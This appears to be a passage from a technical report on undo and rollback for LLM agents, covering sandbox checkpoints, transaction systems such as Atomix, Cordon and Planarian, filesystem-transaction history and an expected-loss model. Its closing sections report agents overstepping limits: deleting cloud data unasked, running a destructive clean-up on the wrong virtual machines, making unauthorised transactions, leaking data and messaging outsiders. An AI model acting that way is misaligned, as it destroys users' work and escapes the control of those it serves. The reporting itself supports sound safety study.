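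Even a complete checkpoint covers only what is inside the sandbox. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python process connected to a database. If a system duplicates the process but not the database, both copies will change the same data.

Restoring the whole sandbox after `clean.sh` ran would bring back the source code, the terminal and any programs that had been running, but customers would still have the emails. If the rollback also returned the agent's memory to its state before the script ran, the agent would have no record of sending the emails. It could then run the script and email everyone again.

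## Actions outside the machine: delaying them or compensating for them

Suppose an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, pays the deposits, and emails the traveller a confirmation. If the traveller then notices that the dates are wrong, restoring the sandbox won't undo any of this, because the reservations are on other companies' computers, the deposits are in their bank accounts, and the email is in the traveller's inbox.

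*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent's conversation and working folder to an earlier point. It cannot undo calls to outside services, but it avoids repeating those made before that point by copying their results from a log. Such protection is not standard. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that none of the 12 agent frameworks it surveys guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

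A harness can delay an outside action until the rest of the work is settled, or let the action happen and compensate for it later. Atomix does one or the other depending on the action.

### How Atomix treats different actions

Atomix is a prototype of about 2,000 lines of Python that runs between an agent and its tools. Each tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies what a call reads or changes and assigns the call to a class.

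| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What happens on abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserve a hotel room | At once | Atomix runs a compensating action, such as a cancellation |
| Bufferable | Write a local file | At commit | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | Send an email | At commit | Atomix discards the email |

Reservations run at once because the agent needs to know whether the hotel has a room. Some cost money to reverse, such as a room with a cancellation fee, but Atomix still counts them as reversible. A transaction for the trip works as follows:

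1. The agent makes the reservations and gets real confirmations. Atomix records how to cancel each one.
2. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix holds the email and replies that it is in a queue.
3. Once every call has returned, the orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents, seals the transaction. Nobody can add to it after that.
4. Atomix checks for conflicts with other agents' work and runs any further check that the developer has supplied.
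5. If the checks pass, Atomix commits, which makes the reservations final and sends the email. Otherwise it discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with those that depend on others.

### When two agents change the same booking

Atomix gives each call a number, called an epoch, which increases over time. For a transaction *T*, let R(*T*) be the set of things it read or changed, and let e(*T*) be its highest epoch. The orchestrator also keeps a number called the frontier for each thing *r*. It may raise frontier(*r*) to a value *e* only after every transaction that touches *r* and has a highest epoch below *e* has committed or aborted. The commit rule is:

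```
T may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)
```

In words, a transaction must wait until all earlier work on everything it touched has finished.

Suppose agent A wants to cancel a booking while agent B wants to change its dates. The booking is a record in the travel company's own system, and its adapter can buffer changes, so neither takes effect before a commit.

1. A reads the booking at epoch 1 and B reads it at epoch 2. Both get version 7.
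2. A asks to cancel it at epoch 3, and B asks to change the dates at epoch 4. So e(A) is 3 and e(B) is 4.
3. B is ready to commit first. The frontier is only 3, because A has not finished, so B has to wait.
4. A asks to commit. The frontier is high enough and the booking is still at version 7, so Atomix cancels the booking, which creates version 8.
5. The orchestrator raises the frontier to 4. B now satisfies the commit rule, but its plan relied on version 7. Atomix aborts B's transaction and B tries again, this time finding that the booking no longer exists.

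Without the version check in the last step, B would change the dates of a cancelled booking. If the date change had been a reversible action at an outside hotel, it would have reached the hotel before the check, and Atomix would have had to compensate for it.

Locking the booking during each call would not prevent this conflict, because both agents read the booking before either changes it. *Atomix* reports tests in which four agents cancelled and modified the same orders. There were nearly five conflicts per run with per-call locks and none in 100 runs with the Atomix system. Locking for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

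Atomix relies on the orchestrator to raise the frontier correctly. When the researchers made it raise the frontier too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order.

### Tests with failing calls and unwanted emails

The main test of recovery used customer-service tasks for an online shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply. A run counted as a clean success if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unwanted changes.

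Atomix achieved this in 17 of 30 runs (57%) and checkpoint replay, which restores the saved state and runs the failed work again, in 16 (53%), a statistical tie. The other six methods achieved it in 0% to 7% of runs. Real services usually fail far less often than those in the test, so the results show how the methods perform under stress rather than how much Atomix would help in normal use.

Atomix's advantage over other methods also varied with the task. One alternative, which combined locks, a log and rollback, succeeded in 3% of the shop tasks. At the same fault rate, it succeeded in 48% of a set of website tasks, compared with 57% for Atomix, and in 32% of desktop tasks, compared with 37% for Atomix.

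Another test checked whether a transaction that later aborted could send emails. Its 500 trials covered five causes of an abort, including a failed tool, a timeout and a rejected plan.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails it should have, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking everything. A saga does badly here because it sends each email immediately and cannot recall it.

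Try-confirm-cancel asks each tool to prepare an action and then confirm or cancel it. Both this method and the one with locks and a log matched Atomix because the researchers had written special code to delay emails in each. Atomix's advantage is that it needs less code, about 17 lines per tool, compared with roughly 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for locks and a log.

In all 500 trials, something triggered an abort. But if the agent books the wrong city and no check catches it, Atomix commits the booking and sends the confirmation. In a test of 22 transactions with wrong content, Atomix committed all 22 on its own and none when a check was added before the commit. A user's approval could serve as that check.

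Atomix also controls only the calls that go through its adapters. It could hold an email that the agent sends with an email tool, but `clean.sh` contacts the mail server directly, so its emails would go out immediately.

### Cordon's outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that treats a whole task as one transaction. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and puts outgoing messages and requests in an "effect outbox". It checks the files and the outbox together, then either applies the file changes and sends the outbox's contents or discards both.

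Each entry in the outbox records where the message is going, what it contains and which earlier results it came from. In the researchers' example, an agent reads a log that contains an API key, summarises it and drafts a Slack message from the summary. Each step looks reasonable alone, but Cordon can trace the message back to the key and block it. A similar check might have caught the password in the build log.

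After a crash, Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Once a message has gone out, Cordon can only record it so that someone can investigate it or compensate for it.

Cordon stopped all 45 harmful workflows in Chen and colleagues' main test, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, so its success rate elsewhere could well be lower. Cordon also blocks network access for shell commands by default, so the emails in `clean.sh` would probably fail instead of waiting in the outbox.

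### Planarian: local checkpoints with remote compensation

Planarian, which Guo and colleagues published in September 2026, is designed to return a sandbox and the outside services it has used to the same moment, called a statepoint. It saves the sandbox's files with ZFS and its running processes with CRIU, but for outside services it saves only a position in a log of the agent's requests.

The requests pass through a proxy, a program that forwards them and prepares a compensating action for each. Suppose the agent changes the price of ten products in a remote database:

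1. The proxy copies the ten old rows into a separate table.
2. It makes the change that the agent requested.
3. It records which rows the change affected.

The proxy runs all three steps as one database transaction, so the change cannot take effect without a record of how to reverse it. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox and reverses the logged requests, newest first, until it reaches the saved position. It then restores the files and processes.

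The proxy does not forward any request that it cannot make reversible. This is stricter than Atomix, which would let the agent send an email at the end of the task. *CoAgent* describes software for tasks that several agents share. The software blocks an agent from sending an email or making a payment until every agent ahead of it in the order has committed, then notifies the agent that it may proceed.

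After a rollback, Planarian keeps the agent's conversation and gives the harness a notice to add to it. The notice describes the restored state and the results of earlier attempts from that point, so the agent knows that its later changes no longer exist and what went wrong last time.

In a Mario game, an agent that could roll back and read these notes scored 15 times as high as one without snapshots. In two other games it scored 1.4 times as high. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the notes.

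Guo and colleagues measured the overhead by replaying recorded agent sessions, with a snapshot after each tool call or database request.

| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian |
|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% |
| 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database | 3% |

Only the database tasks involved a remote service, and the prototype can reverse only database requests. To cover the trip, a developer would have to write code for the airline, the hotel and the car-rental company. The published results for the database tasks measure speed, so they are good evidence that this kind of recovery is fast enough to be practical but weak evidence that it is reliable. Replaying a recording also cannot show whether an agent would choose the right point to roll back to.

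### Wrong labels

Atomix can delay an email only if the adapter classes it as irreversible. In a test that gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. When an adapter listed too little of what a call could change, Atomix missed conflicts and broke the task's rules in 66 of 200 trials. Listing too much was safe, but it can make agents wait unnecessarily.

Developers cannot simply copy these classes from the tools' own descriptions. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which a tool's description can mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these descriptions into classes for 481 tools and compared them with their own draft labels. The two differed for 118 tools. For 20 of those, following the description would have let a call run without the approval that the draft label required.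 Either source could be wrong, but developers have to decide which one the harness follows.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines the descriptions of 98,291 MCP tools. Many tools provide ways to cancel a call or find out whether it took effect, but the MCP standard has no complete way to describe them, so each harness developer has to work them out separately for every tool.

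### Services that offer no way back

In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, but together they are €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and then finds that the flight is non-refundable, which leaves the traveller with a €900 flight and nowhere to stay.

No compensating action can fix this, but the agent could have avoided it by asking for both prices first, or by placing temporary holds that expire unless someone confirms them. Both methods depend on what the airline and the hotel offer. An agent's developer can add an adapter for an airline's booking service but cannot make the airline give refunds.

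### Other people's reactions

A compensating action reverses what the agent did but not what other people did in response. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. The withdrawal succeeds but does not undo what the supplier did.

Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, so a rollback could erase a colleague's later correction to one of the ten prices. This assumption is reasonable for a test database that only the agent uses, but much less so for a company's live database, where undo matters most.

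### Lost replies and failed cancellations

If an agent sends a payment for an invoice and the connection drops before a reply arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. Retrying could pay the invoice twice, requesting a refund could return money that never left the account, and assuming the payment succeeded could leave the invoice unpaid. Databases that share a transaction can resolve this uncertainty with a recovery procedure, but most outside services do not take part in such transactions.

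Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. This works only if the second request has the same key as the first. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) advises against relying on the model to supply the key, and Atomix gets it from the tool or the adapter instead. Comparing the content of requests would catch many duplicates, but it could also block a second payment of the same amount that the user wanted. Neither method helps if the first payment was a mistake.

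The compensating action can fail too, for example if the hotel's cancellation service is down. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that works backwards through a log of the agent's actions instead of having the model plan the recovery. This makes the agent less likely to miss a booking, but the hotel can still refuse the cancellation.

Atomix reports any failed compensation to a person. In 600 trials in which each compensation had a 30% chance of failing, 43 left something behind, and Atomix identified all of them. In a similar set of trials with this reporting switched off, 36 transactions wrongly appeared clean. An accurate report helps only if someone reads it in time to act, for example by phoning the hotel before the stay begins.

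Delayed actions can also fail when the transaction commits. If a transaction has to make a payment and send an email, Atomix does one after the other, so the payment might succeed and the email fail even after several attempts. Atomix then records which action took effect, but it cannot guarantee that either both happen or neither does unless the bank and the mail server support a shared commit.

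### Agents that need a real reply

Delaying an action also delays its result. Suppose an agent is negotiating a group rate with a hotel by email. It has to send an offer to find out what the hotel will accept. If Atomix holds the offer until the transaction ends, the hotel cannot reply and the agent cannot continue. TxOS had the same problem with programs that wait for a reply before they commit.

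The developer could end the transaction after each email, but each offer would then be final once sent. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that compensation is sometimes the best protection available for this kind of work. For example, the agent could withdraw an offer, although the hotel would still know how much the agent had been willing to pay.

Payments cause a similar difficulty. If Atomix holds a payment, then instead of a receipt the agent gets a message that the payment is queued, so it cannot put the receipt number in the traveller's confirmation or use it in a later booking. Delay therefore suits actions at the end of a task, such as a final report or an announcement, better than actions in the middle.

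### How common rollback is

*Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026 by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, found that 27 of 435 works offered some form of rollback. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's own memory or reverse a partly finished task, and Ding and colleagues believe that few can undo outside effects such as payments. The survey focuses on agents that keep information between tasks, so the share might differ for coding agents.

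*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines several newer recovery systems, including Planarian, and finds that they all still require someone to sort out effects that have already reached an outside service.

Backup software companies now offer or plan rollback for agents, but the available descriptions are mostly the vendors' own claims. Rubrik announced Agent Rewind in August 2025. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes*, the company claims that it can trace an agent's actions to the original prompt and reverse changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. That list does not include emails or payments. NAND Research's *Rubrik Agent Rewind* adds that the agents must be "observable and cooperative". Lagonsin's *Cohesity unveils Enterprise AI Resilience for safe scale* (2026) reports that Cohesity, a competitor,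 claimed in March 2026 that its new strategy would allow rapid recovery from agents' unintended or malicious actions. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cohesity later announced a recovery product with ServiceNow and Datadog, due before the end of 2026, that is meant to restore agents and their data from immutable snapshots.

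## Why snapshots spread and filesystem transactions did not

Backup companies now market rollback for agents, while no major operating system encourages programs to use filesystem transactions. The table compares the main ways to undo changes to data, including Transactional NTFS (TxF).

| System | Who starts the unit of undo | Must programs change? | What other programs see meanwhile | Who commits | What it leaves out | Adoption |
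|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database transaction | The client program | Yes | Old data, or they wait | The client program | Everything outside the database | Very wide |
| TxF | The program | Yes | Old files, and their writes fail | The program | Network shares, other filesystems | Very few users |
| Btrfs transaction calls | The program | Yes | New data at once | The program | Any way to abort | Removed in 2018 |
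| TxOS | The program or its launcher | No, if a launcher starts it | Old files, but they may freeze if they conflict | The program or its launcher | Network connections | Research only |
| QuickSilver | The operating system or the user | No | Locked files | The operating system or the user | Mistakes found after the commit | One IBM laboratory |
| Volume snapshot | An administrator or a schedule | No | New data at once | Nobody | Other volumes and machines | Very wide |
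| Hidden Git repository | The harness | No | New data at once | Nobody | Ignored files, large new files, anything outside the project | Included in some coding tools |
| YoloFS | The harness | No | Old files | The user | Remote services | Research, free to install |
| Sandbox checkpoint | The harness or the user | No | Usually no outside program shares the files | Nobody | Remote services | Offered by sandbox hosts |

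Snapshots work with unmodified programs, but that alone cannot explain their success, because QuickSilver and TxOS ran unmodified programs too.

### The reasons developers gave

Microsoft blamed the lack of interest in TxF mainly on its complexity. Borisov justified deprecating the Btrfs calls by saying they lacked users, and complained that they cluttered a field in the kernel's record of each open file.

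The Ceph team's *File Systems Unfit As Distributed Storage Backends* (2019) cites eight earlier works on filesystem transactions and concludes that nobody adopted these research systems because they were slow, did too little, or had a complicated interface or implementation. Ceph's developers knew the difficulties well from trying to build on a filesystem's own transactions, but the paper doesn't match the four reasons to particular systems.

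Poor performance could explain why some transactional systems, such as Amino and Valor, did not spread, but it cannot be the whole explanation. TxOS slowed compilation only slightly, and TxFS, which Hu and colleagues designed to have a simple interface, was fast enough for SQLite and Git.

All these accounts come from people who built or maintained storage systems. Why ordinary application developers stayed away is largely a matter of inference.

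### Rewriting, locks and long transactions

A developer who used TxF still needed another way to save files on network shares, macOS and Linux. That method usually worked on local Windows drives too, so there was little reason to write and test both. The Btrfs transaction calls had the same problem because they worked only on Btrfs. TxOS and QuickSilver spared developers from rewriting their programs but required users to replace their operating system, which is a much bigger change.

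Locks could also annoy people who had never chosen to use transactions, for example by blocking a developer's edit. Databases impose similar waits, but their client programs are written to handle them. Isolation can't explain every failure, though, because the Btrfs calls didn't hide changes from other programs and still failed.

Long transactions tie up locks, memory or log space. After one change to Btrfs's code, a program that held a transaction open could cause a deadlock. The developers fixed this by counting open transactions and giving programs a separate function for starting them. However, saving a document takes a fraction of a second, so the problems of long transactions do not explain why so few developers used TxF for ordinary saving. They would matter far more for an agent that works for an hour.

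Maintainers had to support all this for very few users. ReFS, Microsoft's newer filesystem, lacks transactions, and a filesystem specialist in Gilbert's forum thread inferred from this that demand did not justify the work. That is an outsider's guess, but it fits Microsoft's stated aim of leaving out features of limited value. The work of maintaining transactions explains why companies stopped investing in them, but not why demand was weak to begin with.

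### Simpler ways to survive a crash

The best explanation for weak demand is that developers already had simpler ways to protect data from a crash. On Linux, a program can safely replace `report.txt` in four steps:

1. It writes the complete new version to `report.tmp` in the same folder.
2. It calls `fsync` on that file, which waits until the contents are on the drive.
3. It renames `report.tmp` to `report.txt`, which replaces the old version in a single step.
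4. It calls `fsync` on the folder, so that the change of name is on the drive too.

If the power fails, the program finds either the old report or the complete new one, and perhaps a leftover temporary file. Other programs never see half a report or have to wait for a lock. Like `ReplaceFile` on Windows, the method protects only one file at a time.

SQLite handles small changes to large collections of data. Developers include this library in their own programs, and it stores database tables in an ordinary file. In its rollback mode, SQLite copies the parts it is about to overwrite into a journal file and makes sure the journal is on the drive. It then changes the database and deletes the journal, which commits the transaction. If SQLite finds a journal after a crash, it copies the old parts back into the database.

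TxF's undo files work on much the same principle, but SQLite's transaction code is included in the program and doesn't rely on the operating system, so developers can use it on Windows, macOS and Linux. The data has to be in SQLite's file, which suits a photo library's labels but not source code.

### Applications that still lost data

Demand was weak even though developers had not solved the problem of recovering from crashes. *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) tested 11 widely used applications, including Git, SQLite and PostgreSQL. Its tool, ALICE, records an application's system calls and works out which changes might be on the drive after a crash. It then constructs the resulting files and checks whether the application can recover.

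ALICE found 60 vulnerabilities, and seven applications could lose data. Some vulnerabilities required a filesystem with unusually weak guarantees, but 17 could occur on ext4 and 31 on Btrfs at the time. Each vulnerability counted is a place in the source code that depends on the filesystem's behaviour, and Pillai and colleagues warn against ranking the applications by these counts.

Only three of the 60 vulnerabilities involved skipping step 2 and renaming a file before its contents were safely on the drive. Many filesystems already guarded against this by saving the contents before the rename. Omitting a needed `fsync` on a folder was more common, and six applications did it. The database HSQLDB deleted the old file before renaming the new one, and could fail if those changes reached the drive in the wrong order.

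SQLite had no vulnerabilities with a write-ahead log and one in rollback mode, where it did not make sure that the deletion of its journal had reached the drive. A crash could therefore undo the latest transaction. SQLite's developers replied that rollback mode did not guarantee that the transaction would survive a crash.

A year later, in *Crash Consistency*, Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues described an experiment readers could try on a default installation of Fedora or Ubuntu. If they committed a change to Git, waited five seconds and pulled the power plug, the repository would probably be corrupted, though they could usually recover from a clone. The applications have changed since then, so the results do not show how common these faults are now.

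Such faults produced little demand for transactions, partly because users seldom lose power at the moment that would trigger one. Pillai and colleagues believe people blame most of the resulting damage on something else or never report it. Developers acted on five of the vulnerabilities the researchers reported, but often dismissed those that current filesystems were unlikely to trigger.

Pillai and colleagues advised developers to use a library such as SQLite wherever possible. They also considered extending the standard file interface, but called that interface "resistant to change" and cited Microsoft's advice against using TxF. SQLite is easier to adopt because each developer can choose it without waiting for everyone else.

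### How snapshots avoided these obstacles

An administrator could turn on snapshots without help from software developers, and they then covered every program that wrote to the volume. Snapshots required no long-held locks, and nobody had to decide when a task had finished. Programs could still read each other's changes as usual, so a compiler could read what an editor had just saved.

The people who set up snapshots benefited from them directly. An administrator who scheduled hourly snapshots could restore a colleague's deleted folder the same afternoon. With TxF, application developers did the work, and their customers benefited only if a crash interrupted a save.

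Backup gave companies a reason to want snapshots beyond recovering files deleted by mistake. A backup program that takes two hours to copy a busy drive may save one file as it was at the start and a related file as it was at the end. If the program copies from a snapshot instead, both files come from the same moment, and people can keep working during the backup.

Developers of copy-on-write filesystems could add snapshots to a mechanism they needed anyway for crash safety. The extra work was not simple, but it served many users.

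Changing filesystems was still an obstacle. As Zhong and colleagues point out, ZFS and Btrfs use their own on-disk formats, so people with data on another filesystem have to move it. LVM and Windows's Volume Shadow Copy offered snapshots without moving the data, but their storage use was less predictable.

Snapshots are convenient, but they lack the main advantages of transactions. They do not hide an unfinished task's changes from other programs or keep those changes separate from other users' work. This was usually acceptable for an administrator restoring one folder.

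### What agents make easier

A harness can start and end a unit of undo around each command, so nobody has to rewrite compilers, scripts or package managers. TxF, by contrast, needed thousands of application developers to change how their programs saved files. An agent filesystem could reach many users through a few harnesses, some of which already provide the hooks that YoloFS uses.

Frequent saving also adds little delay, because a harness can save while the agent waits for its model. Wang and Zheng estimate that wait at between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds. However, only work done between commands can overlap with it. BranchFS's slow file access during a build could not, because the model was waiting for the build to finish.

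An agent's user can also review its work. A program using TxF normally committed its own changes, including its mistakes, whereas in YoloFS the user decides whether to keep the agent's changes after seeing them. Demand may also be stronger, because people will probably notice a deleted project but might never trace a corrupted file to a missing `fsync`.

Wang and Zheng argue that TxOS's transactions were too short-lived for agents and required deep changes to the kernel. BranchFS's branches can stay open indefinitely and contain further branches. They also don't need administrator rights, so they are easier to use on a shared computer.

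### What remains difficult

Developers will still want to edit files while an agent works. BranchFS makes the project read-only, which is tolerable for five minutes but not for an afternoon, and YoloFS leaves any merging to other tools.

Wang and Zheng propose starting with the easy case, in which separate attempts have changed different files. Even then, a merge can produce broken code. If an agent renames a function throughout the project while the developer adds a call to the old name in a new file, the changes do not overlap, but the merged program will not work. A harness would need to rerun the tests on the combined version.

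Changes outside the drive remain a separate problem. Wang and Zheng suggest holding network requests until a branch commits, but BranchFS does not do this.

An agent filesystem inside the kernel would also need long-term maintenance. YoloFS includes 2,700 lines of kernel code and supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0, and later kernels may require changes to that code. BranchFS avoids this maintenance by running outside the kernel, but its file access is slower. According to Zhong and colleagues, AgentFS stores files in a SQLite database and takes a snapshot by copying the database file. This design reuses a mature library, but copying the whole database could become slow as it grows.

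### Atomic writes in Linux

Linux's developers have been cautious about adding even atomic writes, a much smaller guarantee than a file transaction. An atomic write reaches the drive completely or not at all, so a power failure never leaves a database with half of a new page. In Linux 6.13, a program could write only one filesystem block this way, according to the news site LWN. On an ordinary PC, ext4 limits a block to 4 KB, although databases often benefit from 16 KB atomic writes.

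In May 2025, ext4 maintainer Ted Ts'o announced atomic writes covering several blocks for volumes that use the bigalloc option. That spring, according to LWN, kernel developer Mike Snitzer had questioned the lack of a method that every Linux filesystem could use. A program that relied on one filesystem's method might not work on another.

As of March 2026, ext4 and XFS supported atomic writes only with direct I/O, which bypasses the kernel's cache of file data (Corbet, 2026, *The ongoing quest for atomic buffered writes*). Proposals for atomic writes that use the cache had stalled over their complexity and doubts about whether anyone needed them. PostgreSQL was the most likely user. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, estimated that well over half of its users could not benefit from direct I/O, but some kernel developers still preferred to help PostgreSQL move to it.

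A possible solution was to start writing the data to the drive immediately instead of leaving it in the cache. In August 2026, Mujoo (2026) was still answering review comments on the third draft of patches to do this.

Even a finished version would protect only a single write to one file, so it could not group the deletion of two files or reverse either deletion. Kernel developers raised doubts about complexity and demand even when a major database project wanted the feature, and they might respond similarly to full transactions for agents.

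### How agent undo is reaching users

In early 2026, none of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared used an agent filesystem for its sandbox. Claude Code and Copilot used Bubblewrap, a program that restricts which files a command can see. Codex and Cursor used Linux's Landlock, Gemini CLI used Docker, and OpenCode had no sandbox. The code for YoloFS and BranchFS is public, but users have to install it themselves.

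Companies' existing undo features mostly rely on older technology. OpenCode uses Git, Replit uses Btrfs, and Microsoft's Microbots project stages agents' changes with OverlayFS, which is already part of Linux. Their developers did not have to persuade anyone to accept a new kernel feature.

Cloud sandboxes are probably the easiest place to introduce agent filesystems. The host chooses the kernel and can install a module for every customer, and a developer is less likely to be editing the same files in another program. On personal computers, harness makers would have to support several operating systems and handle changes people make while the agent is working. They are more likely to start with snapshots or staging outside the kernel than to wait for operating systems to offer transactions again.

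## Reversible environments compared with careful agents

No form of undo will stop an agent from running `clean.sh`. A more careful agent might read the script first, notice that it deletes the source code and ask the developer what to do. Companies can work on both undo and more careful agents, but each takes engineering time away from the other.

Reversible environments have the clearest advantage over careful agents when the agent doesn't understand what it is doing. A snapshot saves the source code whether the agent was careless, obeyed malicious instructions on a web page or ran a compiled program that it could not read. The protection also still works when the model changes. An engineer can test it in an afternoon by deleting files and restoring them, while testing an agent's carefulness takes much longer. If an agent does no harm in 3,000 test tasks, the tester can be 95% confident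 only that it does harm in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar tasks.

Careful agents have the advantage where a filesystem can't undo the damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could have checked whether its test environment shared a storage volume with the live service. The same checking can prevent mistakes with emails, payments and passwords, which no filesystem can reverse. Prevention also works when nobody would have noticed the damage in time to undo it, and it doesn't erase a colleague's later edits, as restoring a snapshot can.

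### Expected loss per task

A short formula makes the two approaches easier to compare. Let *p* be the chance that an agent does something harmful during a task, and *L* the average loss if nobody reverses it. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that someone notices in time and that undo covers, and *R* the cost of restoring the old state. Let *o* be the overhead of undo per task, including storage, slower file access and time the user spends reviewing changes.

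```
expected loss = p(1 − c)L + pcR + o
```

The first term is the harm that undo doesn't reverse, and the second is the cost of reversing the rest. As an illustration with hypothetical figures, suppose an agent does harm in one of every 1,000 tasks, the average loss is $10,000, restoring costs $50, and undo works for 60% of harmful actions.

| Measure | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|
| None | $10.00 |
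| Training that halves harmful actions | $5.00 |
| Undo | $4.03 + *o* |
| Both | $2.02 + *o* |

Because restoring uses few resources here, undo that works for 60% of harmful actions is almost as useful as training that prevents 60% of them. The choice depends largely on whether it is easier to raise the share of harmful actions that can be undone (*c*) or to lower how often the agent takes them (*p*).

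Undo and training also make each other less valuable. Undo alone saves $5.97 per task before its running cost, but only about $3 once training has halved the harmful actions. If training reduced them to one in 100,000 tasks, undo would save 6 cents per task.

Even at the original rate, the running cost could determine which approach is better. Automatic snapshots cost very little, but staging requires a review. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, a six-minute review costs $6 per task, which is more than undo saves. The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of training. A more cautious agent may ask more questions, take longer or refuse safe work.

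The first row of the table is also too pessimistic for many developers, who can already reverse some losses with Git. The benefit of a new system is only the additional share of losses it makes reversible.

Raising *c* becomes harder as tasks spread across more systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that one task may edit local files, add rows to a database, change settings and call a web service, and that these systems keep versions in different ways or not at all. If a task changed four such systems and each could restore its part 88% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 60% of the time. The paper proposes giving every task an identifier that each system records with its changes. A coordinating program could then find all the task's changes and reverse some with snapshots and others with compensating actions.

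### When the largest losses are the ones undo misses

The calculation above assumes that the harmful actions that undo covers cost as much, on average, as those it misses. Suppose instead that the covered ones cost $1,000 each and the missed ones $23,500. The average is still $10,000 and undo still works for 60% of cases, but it reduces the expected loss only from $10 to $9.43, plus *o*.

This may be closer to reality. A leaked customer database or a large payment to the wrong account could easily cost more than a deleted source directory. There are exceptions, such as the developer who lost 48,000 files from one drive. Percentages from public reports can't confirm this because they measure the number of incidents, not the money lost.

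The same figures show how much more careless an agent can become before undo loses its net benefit. In the first example, the benefit disappears if undo makes harmful actions about 2.5 times as common, even if running it adds no overhead. In the second, it disappears if harmful actions increase by just over 6%.

### Early work on reversibility in reinforcement learning

Researchers tried to teach agents about reversibility before language models used tools. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) described an agent that learned two skills together: doing a task and returning to the starting position. Before each action, the agent estimated how likely it was to be able to return afterwards. If the likelihood was too low, it abandoned the attempt and went back. People then had to reset the agent less often.

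In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues instead trained a program to guess which of two observations came first. A whole glass always comes before a broken one, so if the program can reliably tell the order, the change between them is probably irreversible. An agent could use these guesses to avoid such changes, for example in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck there.

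Both methods learned from many attempts in one small simulated world. An agent with a shell encounters scripts it has never seen, so developers now try to train more general caution.

### How successive OpenAI models treated users' data

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of that caution. The testers placed a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace, then gave the agent a difficult task that it could complete without overwriting them. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least expensive.

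| Score (1 is best) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not overwrite the user's data | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Also completed the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The newer models were slightly worse at leaving the data alone. OpenAI previously relied on extra instructions to make its models cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently and without those instructions. The comparison may reflect different instructions as well as different training. The testers chose situations where mistakes are likely, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that Sol overwrites data in 17% of ordinary tasks.

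OpenAI also had each model continue unfinished coding sessions from its employees, while another model simulated the tools. Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, although the rate was still low. In real use inside the company, an employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others instead, possibly losing unsaved work. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence explains part of the increase.

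The next model did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files or accounts. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting.

| Share of tests with this outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
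|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Training eliminated destructive actions in these tests, but so did giving the older model a confirmation policy. The second result also depends partly on training, because OpenAI trains its models to follow such policies. Astra's remaining failures were mostly transactions, leaks and messages, which are the hardest to undo, so a filesystem snapshot would have added little protection. In the formula, *c* may fall as *p* does, because training first removes the mistakes that undo would have handled best.

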